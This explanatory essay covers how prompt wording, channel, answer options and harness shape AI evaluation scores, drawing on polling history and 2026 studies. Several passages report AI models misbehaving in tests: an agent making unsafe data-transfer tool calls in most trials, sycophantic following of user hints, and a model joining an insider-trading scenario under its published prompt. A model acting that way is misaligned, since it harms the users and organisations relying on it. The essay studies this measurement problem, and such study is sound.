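# Separating Model Behaviour from the Measurement Interface in AI Evaluation

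## What a measurement interface is

An AI evaluation is a test that researchers run on an AI system to learn what it can do or how it behaves. In most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, a researcher sends the model some text, the model replies, and a program turns the reply into a score. Developers, regulators and academics use these scores to compare models. The score depends on the model and on the measurement interface, which consists of the wording of the question, the route by which the question arrives and the reply comes back, and the answer options available. When two models score differently, the cause may be the models, the interface, or both. Separating these causes is a problem of experimental design that survey researchers and psychologists were working on long before language models existed.

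### One question and the choices behind it

Suppose a language model is working as an agent, able to operate other software through tool calls (structured commands that a program carries out). It is about to send a data file to an outside recipient. The organisation's transfer rule either covers or excludes that recipient, and a researcher wants to know whether the rule makes any difference to the model. For *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 such situations, each in a safe and an unsafe version that differ in one fact, and tested six models on them.

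In one of their procedures the model receives the task, the facts, the events so far and the proposed tool call, and has to reply with one line: ALLOW or BLOCK. That looks like a plain question. To get from it to a number, Chen and colleagues still had to settle all of the following:

- whom to address (they cast the model as an isolated evaluator without tools, and not as the agent about to act);
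- how to phrase the instruction (they wrote four versions, which stress the action, its effect, the user's authorisation or the safety constraint);
- which language to use (English);
- which answers to offer (two, with no way to reply "check with the user first");
- how much randomness to allow in the model's replies (a "temperature" setting of 0.2) and how often to ask (twice per instruction, so eight times per situation);
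- what to do with malformed replies (keep them on file, but never recode them as safety decisions);
- what to count (the share of BLOCK verdicts).

Another team could reasonably have made any of these choices differently. Under this procedure, one of the six models, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered BLOCK in 59.4% of unsafe trials and 0.6% of safe ones. Chen and colleagues also put the same model in the agent's role, where it could make the proposed call, do something else or stop. In that role, it made the unsafe call 98.3% of the time. GLM would look moderately careful to a reader who saw only its verdicts, but reckless to one who saw only its actions.

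Even a simple quiz question can be presented and scored in different ways. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses "Which animal is a mammal?" to illustrate three protocols. The options and their order stay the same, but the protocols differ in whether the researcher shows labels beside the options and whether the scoring uses an option's text or its label. Published results seldom show such choices. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) observes that every study picks some wording, and that this wording never appears in the reported number.

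### The target system and three factors of the interface

The *target system* is what a claim is about, either a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) or a model together with a specified product around it. The *measurement interface* is everything else between the question a researcher has in mind and the recorded answer. Three parts of it matter most often.

The *wording factor* is how the researcher phrases the instruction and the item while keeping the intended meaning fixed. Chen and colleagues' four instructions are one example. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models personality questionnaires with five versions of every item, the original and four paraphrases.

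The *channel factor* is the route that carries the question to the model and the reply back. A text chat window and a voice assistant are two channels. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares two channels for agents, the Model Context Protocol (a standard format for tool calls) and the command line (where the agent types commands as a programmer would).

The *option factor* covers which answers or actions are available, their labels and order, and how fine the answer scale is. Schwager and colleagues labelled the same five-point scale 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. Chen and colleagues changed which actions were available. In some runs the model could only make the proposed tool call or stop, and in others it could also make a different call.

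Besides wording, channel and options, the interface includes the temperature setting and the program that reads the replies. In tests of agents, researchers call the software around the model (prompts, tools, context handling and answer parsing) the *harness*. It affects wording, channel and options.

Some changes are hard to attribute to one factor. A researcher might give a model a tool for ending the conversation, to find out whether it would leave an abusive one. The tool adds both a new option, leaving, and a new channel, the tool call. If the model behaves differently than it does in an ordinary chat, the comparison cannot show which of the two was responsible. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, offered the exit in three forms: a tool, a string of characters that the model could write in its reply, and an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave.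 On continuations of real conversations, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the form of the exit. The prompts on which a given model left also varied substantially with the form of the exit.

Holding the option fixed and varying the channel is the right way to separate their effects, but this comparison also varies other things. The tool and the string both require a change to the model's standing instructions. The inserted question does not, and it also forces a decision that might otherwise never have come up. Ensign and colleagues moved the question into the standing instructions to test whether placement explained the difference, but they got yet another pattern of exits and left the matter unresolved. A study that offers the option to stop only as a tool should attribute its result to the option and the channel together.

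### Where the target system ends

Whether an exit tool counts as part of the interface depends on the claim being tested. Ensign and colleagues report that by July 2025 Anthropic had given its model Claude Opus 4 a working tool for ending conversations. The tool is part of the thing under study if the claim is about how that product treats its users, but it is part of the interface if the claim is about the model's weights, because it is then one of several ways to offer an exit.

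The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, raises the same question far more often. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, and the company periodically revises it, but the revisions do not apply to the API (the programming interface through which developers send text to the model). Suppose a tester finds that the app hedges more on political questions than it did six months ago, and knows that Anthropic has replaced both the model and the system prompt in the meantime. This may be a sound finding about the app, but it is not a sound finding about the weights, because the new system prompt could account for the whole change.

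Agent benchmarks require a similar decision. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, point out that agent tests such as the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench usually score a model together with a scaffold, the program that manages the model's search, tools and error recovery. The scaffold contributes substantially to performance, so an "ability" estimated from these scores partly reflects the scaffold, which is fine if the claim is about the model and scaffold together.

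A single prompt can contain parts of both the target and the interface. Schwager and colleagues had each model answer as one of five personas, and they wanted to measure the persona. Its content therefore belonged to the target, while the sentences describing it belonged to the interface. Inspecting the prompt would not have revealed this division, so the researcher has to state the claim before separating the target from the interface.

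### The vocabulary of experiments

A *factor* is anything an experimenter varies on purpose, and its *levels* are the values it takes. Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with two factors of two levels each. For the factor they call framing, they either told the model that its reply was a checkpoint decision, with no tool run and no further turn, or let it continue the task. For the action space, they either restricted the model to making the proposed call or stopping, or left other actions open. Each of the four combinations of levels is a *cell*.

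A *replicate* is a repeated draw from the same model on the same item in the same cell. Language models normally reply with some randomness, so one reply is weak evidence of how a model usually answers. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* has eight replicates in each of eight cells for each of 338 starting states, or 21,632 replies.

*Pairing* means comparing conditions on the same items or starting states, so that differences between items, such as difficulty, cancel. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) pairs Chinese and English answers by model, repeat, questionnaire and item, and computes a difference only where there is a valid score in both languages.

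The problem with the stop button is *confounding*, meaning two factors change together, so nobody can tell their effects apart. More replicates do not help because both factors change in every replicate.

The *main effect* of a factor is the effect of changing it, averaged over the levels of the other factors. An *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of another. Chen and colleagues scored six models on how much more often each made the proposed call when it was safe than when it was unsafe. For one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, widening the action space lowered the score by 8.3 percentage points under the checkpoint framing and by 32.4 points when the model simply continued the task. The average drop, about 20 points, is the main effect of widening the action space, and the difference between the two drops, about 24 points, is the interaction.

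The model can be one of the factors. An interaction between model and interface then means that the difference between two models depends on how the researcher asked the question.

### Forbidding and allowing: the history in human measurement

Pollsters learned early that the wording of a question can affect the answers. Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Interviewers asked a random half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first half, 75% would not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

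Rugg attributed the 21-point gap between these seemingly opposite questions to the word "forbid", which he said makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap to indifferent people, who favour neither forbidding nor allowing and so answer no to either question. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether the gap arises when people consult their attitude or when they fit it to one of the answers. The experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* support the second account, finding that the two questions are equally valid but that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into "yes" and "no". If so, the answers to Rugg's questions differed by 21 points without any difference in underlying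 opinion.

The effect of asking about "forbidding" rather than "not allowing" also varies between questions. Frankovic notes that in the 1989 US General Social Survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. But in the same survey, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between blacks and whites, while 32% did not want the law to allow them.

Effects can also vary by population. Earlier American experiments had found that adding the word "freedom" to a question raised approval of allowing a speech against religion. *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. The effect replicated in the United States and appeared in four of the other countries. Wording and population therefore interacted, so a pollster who corrected for the American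 effect everywhere would have introduced errors in several countries.

The channel factor also has a counterpart in surveys, the *mode effect*, which is a difference that arises because people answered by another route, for instance to an interviewer rather than on a form. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave the problem a general treatment in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores vary partly because of the trait being measured (trait variance) and partly because of the procedure (method variance). A tester who measures one trait by one method cannot separate the two. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate with each other, and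 more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method.

Much of the published data failed this check. In one study, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated .64 when both were measured by interview, which on its own looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated −.10 with a check-list measure of the same attitude. The check-list had a reliability of only .34, so some of the disagreement is noise. Animal research had the same problem. When hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel, the two measures correlated .87, about as highly as each did with itself on a retest.

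Campbell and Fiske also define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Eight BLOCK verdicts from eight replicates in a single cell are therefore evidence of reliability only. They also recognised that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester intends to study. A tendency to agree with any statement, for example, can be a nuisance to one tester and the subject of another's research. The system prompt can likewise be treated as either, depending on the purpose of the evaluation.

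### What carries over to language models

The split into trait, method and error transfers easily to AI evaluation. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies it to changes in a language model's behaviour and objects that single-score leaderboards rely on the method part being roughly zero. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* draws on generalisability theory, a later branch of psychometrics that estimates how much each condition of measurement contributes to the variance in scores.

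AI researchers have a large advantage over Rugg, who needed two halves of a sample because a person who has just answered the "forbid" question cannot answer the "allow" question independently. A model can answer both independently, provided that the researcher starts a new session and no surrounding software stores earlier ones. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* restarts every draw from the same saved context, so no draw can alter the next. Researchers can therefore test the same model in every cell, on the same item, as often as the budget allows. They lose this advantage when they put all their questions in one conversation. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a housing-survey experiment with random question order, warns that a pooled result then averages over different conversational histories.

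Other differences make measurement harder. People keep their past experiences and political identities whether or not a questionnaire mentions them, whereas a model session, as the same study points out, receives such identities only through the prompt. In the setting Schwager and colleagues describe, the prompt and the weights together serve as both the measuring instrument and the respondent. Rewording a prompt may therefore change the respondent as well as the question, which has no real equivalent in human surveys.

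A thousand replies from one model are a thousand observations of a single respondent. They make the estimate for that model in that cell more precise but give no information about other models. The interview and check-list correlations came from 57 people. A study of six models has only six respondents, too few for correlations of that kind, so it has to rely mostly on deliberately varying the interface within each model.

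## The argument for varying the interface before crediting the model

A tester who finds that one model refuses harmful requests more often than another usually wants to say something about the models. The argument for varying the interface first has four steps:

1. Every recorded behaviour comes from a model and an interface together.
2. A change of interface can move a score by as much as the differences that researchers report between models.
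3. The same change of interface moves different models by different amounts.
4. A difference seen at one interface therefore supports a claim about the models at that interface, and a wider claim needs evidence from several interfaces.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, because a set of weights does nothing until somebody sends it an input and reads the output. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as a function f(M, S, C) of the model's weights M, the scaffolding S (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface) and the context C in which people use it. They imagine two medical advice systems built on identical weights. The first passes the user's question straight to the model, while the second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before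 it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers and the second waits until it has this information, a difference that no test of the weights alone could detect.

According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, evaluations often treat a benchmark score as the model's own capability. The paper reports that the same model can score from near zero to about 90%, depending on the question format, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking, and the maximum answer length.

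### Two observations and four cells

Suppose that model A refuses 80% of a set of harmful requests typed into a chat, and that model B refuses 50% of the same requests when they arrive through a tool. These numbers are invented. It is tempting to conclude that A is the more cautious model by 30 points, but there are two models and two interfaces, so the tester has filled only two of four cells. Here are three ways to fill the others:

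| Explanation | A, text | A, tool | B, text | B, tool | A's lead in text | A's lead with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interface | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All model | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixed | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 | −10 |

All three rows contain the observed pair. The arithmetic shows why the pair cannot choose between them:

observed gap = (A in text − B in text) + (B in text − B with tools)

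The first bracket is the difference between the models in text, and the second is the effect of the interface on B. The 30 points split into 0 + 30 if the whole difference comes from the interface, 30 + 0 if it all comes from the model, and 50 − 20 in the mixed case. Anyone who attributes the full 30 points to the models assumes that B would also have had a 50% refusal rate in text.

Without such an assumption, B's refusal rate in text could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so A's lead in text could be anywhere from −20 to +80 points. Likewise, A's lead with tools could be anywhere from −50 to +50 points. More replicates in the two observed cells would not narrow these ranges.

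In September 2026, journalists compared two OpenAI models using scores from different harnesses. The scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two headline results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories ("compaction"). TNW, which had itself printed the comparison, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Sol's came from the Standard harness.

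On the Standard harness alone, Astra leads by 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large lead, but the other 37 points came from a change in how ARC Prize ran Astra. The comparison lacks a score for Sol with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests that this score would be well above 7.8%, since turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. However, that run used the benchmark's public games, so its figures cannot simply be substituted for the missing score.

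### How far the interface can move a score

The invented example would matter little if real interface effects were small. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured these effects for three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, ToxiGen for implicit hate and XSTest for needless refusals. For each of the 15 model–benchmark pairs, they varied the prompt template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which either read the answer from the model's written reply or took the listed answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Excluding combinations that make no sense, this produced 612 cells. Each model received the same questions, 292 to 295 per benchmark.

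The table compares the largest gap between the three models' average scores with the range of a single model's scores across settings. The last two columns give the shares of variance in the written-reply scores associated with the model and with the settings (template, randomness and examples combined).

| Benchmark | Largest gap between model averages (points) | Range of one model across settings (points) | Variance from model | Variance from settings |
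|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7 | 32–55 | 25% | 19% |
| BBQ | 3 | 37–53 | 9% | 35% |
| ToxiGen | 5 | 35–38 | 2% | 27% |
| XSTest | 9 | 39–43 | 9% | 22% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 11 | 6–8 | – | – |

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, for example, ran from 14.0% to 69.3%. This range exaggerates the effect of the settings because it compares only the two most extreme of 48. Shares of variance are a fairer comparison, and the settings account for more of the variance than the model does on three of the four benchmarks where the two can be compared. Another standard way of dividing the variance reduces the settings' share considerably on ToxiGen and XSTest but leaves it above the model's. The three models are also similar in size and ability, and models that differed more would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

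Larger models seem less sensitive to the interface on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi under four of the settings. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters cut the range of Qwen's scores across settings from 35 points to 7 on XSTest, but increased it from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA. Yi showed the same pattern. Small open models are limited evidence for any general claim, but Astra's gain of more than 35 points between harnesses shows that a leading model's score can change just as much.

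Li and colleagues also ran one Qwen model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. On BBQ, which only two of the packages covered, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. The packages score answers differently, for example by comparing the probability of each answer's full text or of its letter, and they may have sampled different questions, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to the gaps. But if two laboratories each published one of these scores under different model names, readers would think the models differed.

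### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

On both ToxiGen and XSTest, all three models had a lowest score of exactly 50.5%. This suggests that, under some setting, each model's recorded answers all had the same label. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that much of the sensitivity comes from crude scoring and tells us little about how models respond.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where they tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared two kinds of scoring. The usual rigid kind matches replies to an expected format or compares the probabilities of the listed answers. In the other, another language model judges whether a reply means the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template.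 When a language model judged the replies instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

Rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each template and correlated the rankings. The average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A correlation of 1 means the order is always the same, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models gives 0.8. The results barely changed with a different judge, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge's decisions.

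This is strong evidence that rewording a quiz question changes what models get right much less than earlier studies implied. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) also found that the choice of scoring method disrupted results the most. It tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. On average, models answered 60% of questions correctly under every order of the options, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under every scoring method.

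But the scoring program is part of the interface. If a rigid parser rejects one model's correct replies and accepts another's, the resulting gap in scores still comes from the interface rather than the models. Hua and colleagues' finding therefore shows testers which part of the interface to repair first, and supports premise 2 as much as it limits it.

Some sensitivity remains even with the better scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the judge raised the agreement between rankings of the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Agreement reaches 0.90 when three proprietary models are added, probably because they are far enough ahead that templates seldom reorder them. Human annotators also graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 52% of the questions and varied for the other 48%. An average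 can stay steady despite these changes if gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Hua and colleagues also tested only tasks with a correct answer, which a judge can recognise even in unusual phrasing. If a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out through a tool, no reply has been misread, so a judge has nothing to correct.

### Giving every model the same interface

Running all the models through one identical interface is good practice, and it removes the confounding from the example of A and B. It would also be enough if the interface changed every model's score equally, because adding the same 10 points to two scores doesn't change their difference. But in the mixed case, a tester who uses only text finds A ahead by 50 points, and a tester who uses only tools finds B ahead by 10, even though each tester treats the two models identically.

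Li and colleagues tested three models under the same settings, and the models' ranking changed from one setting to another. All six possible rankings appeared on XSTest, five each on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, four on BBQ and three on CrowS-Pairs. The ranking could not change if each setting shifted all three models' scores by the same amount. These reversals are *crossing interactions*, meaning that the setting affects the models differently enough to change which of two models scores higher.

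For each pair of models, Li and colleagues also counted the settings that went against the majority verdict. For the least settled pair on TruthfulQA, this was 47.9% of the settings, close to the maximum of 50%. Part of that disagreement came from mixing two scoring methods, since the figure falls to 36.1% with written replies alone, and the order was the same in all 12 settings with probability scoring alone. On XSTest, all six orders still appeared with written replies alone, and also after excluding settings where the parser often failed to find an answer. Five of the six remained without the most random replies.

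Nearly equal models can swap ranks over a few questions, so a count of reversals should be reported with the margins. In Parupudi's results, four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once, by one question and by three. The other two matter more because they won repeatedly and by larger margins. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations that simply labelled the options with letters, and qwen3-14b won all six that labelled them with digits. Across all the configurations each model won, the median lead was 181.5 questions (about 5 percentage points) for gemma4-31b and 98.5 questions (about 3 percentage points) for qwen3-14b.

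Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so the effect of the labels could partly be a scoring artefact of the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Even so, a tester who used letter labels for every model would have announced a different winner from a tester who used digits.

Parupudi also reports that 95.7% of the average gap between adjacent models in the ranking comes from questions on which at least one change of configuration switches the answer between right and wrong. A high share is to be expected, because about 85% of all questions are of this kind for the average model.

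Premise 3 also holds for behaviour that has no answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds. Two coders, who did not know which scaffold was used, rated how far the model helped the user check its answer on a scale from 0 to 2. A prompt that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Fifteen transcripts per model and scaffold is a small sample, but the difference is large. A tester who left that prompt out would have called the two models about equal, and one who included it would have reported a gap of 1.67 points. Chen and colleagues found that models can even change rank when a tester lets them act instead of asking them for safety verdicts.

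### How much variation is enough

Premise 4 requires only that the evidence be as broad as the claim, not that the result be free of any interface. A study can therefore meet it even though there are endless ways to put a question. Testing one interface is enough to support the claim that A refuses more often than B in a particular chat window with a particular prompt. Anyone who makes the broader claim that A is the more cautious model has to specify which interfaces it covers and test a reasonable selection of them.

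Li and colleagues show how to make this a finite task. They listed the eligible settings in advance, admitting only those with a precedent in existing benchmarks, evaluation software or research on evaluation practice. They then checked whether any pair of models changed order across those settings. If no pair does, the ranking has no reversals on that list, and anyone can check the claim.

Choosing which configurations to list is a judgement, as Parupudi concedes. A reader who thinks probability scoring is unsuitable for chat models can remove two of the 26 configurations, which leaves two possible winners instead of four. A researcher can also treat the chosen interfaces as a sample from a larger population, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does with five instruments.

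The check can also take little work. Li and colleagues needed only two templates and two scoring methods, four settings in all, to find a reversal on four of their five benchmarks. Sometimes the variation will make little difference, as it did for the larger models on XSTest, and the tester can then make a broader claim. But the same Qwen model that moved by 7 points on XSTest moved by 63 on TruthfulQA, which would have been hard to guess without running both.

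### Testing the product that people use

The most practical objection is that users encounter a model only through a product, so the product's interface is the only one worth testing. OpenAI takes roughly this position. It objects that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It therefore recommends that people comparing models use evaluations with those settings.

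For a claim about ChatGPT or Codex, this is right, because the product is then the target system. ARC Prize accepts that there is a legitimate question about how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. It keeps the Standard harness for a different question, namely how models from several providers compare under the same minimal conditions, and it now reports both results with labels. The full set for Astra, by the amount of reasoning the tester allows, shows how much depends on the choice:

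| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. At equal effort, the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum, 45 at high and 80 at low. It also changes the conclusion about reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score. With the adapter, it hardly matters, though a score already near 100% has little room to rise. Someone with results from only one harness could not have predicted the results from the other.

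This matters to anyone who uses a model outside its maker's product. A hospital that builds its own software on a provider's API supplies most of the interface itself, so the score of the maker's chat app is weak evidence about the hospital's system. A ranking of several makers' apps is also weak evidence, because a scaffold that transforms one model's behaviour may have no effect on another's, as Vishwarupe and colleagues' transcripts show. They recommend that anyone making a claim about alignment state which deployed configurations the evidence covers.

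A single product seldom has just one interface. Its users write in different words and languages, and the provider may serve the model by several routes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports differences in behaviour between endpoints offering DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated identical tests. *The name is not the model* found that a safety result obtained by one route did not hold by another, although both advertised the same model name. Neither paper could establish the cause from outside. A company that wants to vouch for its product in actual use therefore has to test it across the routes and languages it offers, and repeat the tests after the product changes.

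## Wording: the same question put in other words

Wording is the easiest part of the interface to vary. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that even changes to spacing and capitalisation could shift a model's answers substantially. It is harder to decide which edits preserve the question's meaning.

### Same question or new question

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues), a public collection of about 250 million model answers to varied benchmark prompts, calls two prompts "intent-preserving" if they are designed to convey the same meaning, so the definition depends on the writer's intent. "Who is the partner of Mario?" and "Answer the following question: Who is the partner of Mario?" clearly meet it.

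Questions about opinions and behaviour are harder. One rough check is whether a sensible person would have any reason to answer the two versions differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) has clear examples of both equivalent and different wordings. It tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, by hinting at an answer in the prompt and checking whether the model follows the hint. "I think the answer is not X" and "I believe the answer isn't X" give the same hint in different words. "A professor in this field insisted that the answer is X" gives a different hint, because an expert's opinion is better evidence than a user's guess.

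Each kind of hint comes in two phrasings, so the researcher can measure how much wording alone changes the model's answers. If rephrasing a guess changes the answers as much as replacing it with a professor's opinion does, the experiment provides no good evidence that the professor matters.

Some research on "prompt sensitivity" includes edits that change more than the wording. *SyPS* (2026) compares a neutral template with others, one of which begins "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable." A model that becomes more agreeable after reading this has responded to new information about the user. That may be a fault, but it isn't evidence that rewording alone changes the model's answers.

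### Why equivalence remains an assumption

The check relies on a reader's judgement, which can fail. "Forbid" and "not allow" look interchangeable, yet Rugg found a 21-point difference between responses to the two wordings. A researcher also cannot establish equivalence by seeing whether a model answers both versions alike, because that is what the experiment is meant to find out. Schwager and colleagues accept that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively. They add that perfectly equivalent variants would leave nothing to measure, because a model that could not distinguish them would answer them identically.

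The usual defence is to borrow prompts that other researchers have used or checked. Schwager and colleagues took their reworded questionnaire items from a validated set, adapted their instructions from published studies, and wrote only the persona variants themselves. Habba and colleagues drew on established benchmarks to write and verify 13 instruction templates for each dataset. Switching templates changed Mistral-7B's average accuracy by up to 8 points.

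Borrowing prompts from other researchers shows that such prompts are in use, which is enough for a claim about current practice, but it does not show that the prompts mean the same thing. One of the borrowed instructions in Schwager and colleagues' set tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, while another only asks how accurately a statement describes "you". The first is a stronger request to play the persona. Their persona variants also differ in meaning. The original describes a 28-year-old who sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, and one of the rewritten versions describes someone under heavy economic pressure. Those two people might reasonably give different answers to a question about worry.

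Published wording can also be unrepresentative. In 35 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, Mistral's score with the original prompts was more than one standard deviation above its average across all the prompt variants. In a safety test, the published wording can instead make a model look worse. For *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, the Aithos Foundation generated 200 variants of a well-known scenario that tempts a model into insider trading and ran each 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never took part in the trade. Llama 3.3 did in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in about 1% with the shorter versions.

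The foundation suspects that the published text has entered training data and now triggers the behaviour it was written to detect, though it leaves the cause open. Length could also explain the difference, because a much shorter version of a detailed scenario has to omit something, possibly the pressure that makes the trade tempting. Variants of roughly the original length are the fairer comparison, and Llama's rate was also raised on those. Even so, a tester who used only the published wording would have got a very poor idea of how Llama handles the scenario in general.

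### Rewording a personality test

Whether a wording effect is large depends on what it is compared with. Schwager and colleagues compared it with the effect of giving the model a different personality to play, which ought to change its answers to a personality test. They tested 13 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on two questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

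Five parts of the prompt varied: the persona, the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the symbols that label the options. Each had five versions, so running every combination takes 3,125 prompts per item, or 137,500 per model for the Big Five.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five options, rather than one chosen answer. They then compared prompts using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into another, where shifting all the probability by one step on the scale costs 1. Here is an invented example, with the last row showing how far apart the running totals are:

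| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Prompt B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| A, running total | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| B, running total | 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Difference | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 70 percentage points, so the distance is 0.7 of a scale point. The average answer also moves by 0.7, from 3.0 to 3.7. But the distance can also measure changes that don't move the average. If the model puts all the probability on 3 under one prompt and splits it equally between 1 and 5 under another, the average is 3 both times, while the distance is 2.

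Schwager and colleagues first held the persona and the item fixed and measured the average distance between the answers to any two of the remaining 625 prompts. On the Big Five, it ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. Swapping one reasonable prompt for another typically moved the answers by about half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. The Dark Triad results covered almost the same range. Larger models were steadier in the Llama and Qwen families, where the distance fell to 0.58 in the largest model of each, but the smallest Ministral and Gemma models were steadier than the larger ones.

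In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. Schwager and colleagues take this as reassurance that the different wordings are equivalent, because the paraphrases, where a change in meaning is easiest to suspect, had the smallest effects. The argument is convincing for the symbols, since relabelling a scale from 1–5 to I–V doesn't change its meaning. It is weaker for the instructions, because one of them tells the model to match its description.

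### The artefact share

To compare all this with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explains. They squared the distances between prompts to get a total variation, then recalculated it using only pairs of prompts that share the same version of a part. The proportion by which the variation falls is that part's R². For each item, the *artefact share* is

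artefact share = (sum of R² for the four parts that should not matter) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 12%, the symbols 12%, the item wording 4% and the persona wording 2%. The last four are artefacts and add up to 30%, so the artefact share is 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%. The formula leaves out the remaining 50%, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to interactions between the parts and did not break down further.

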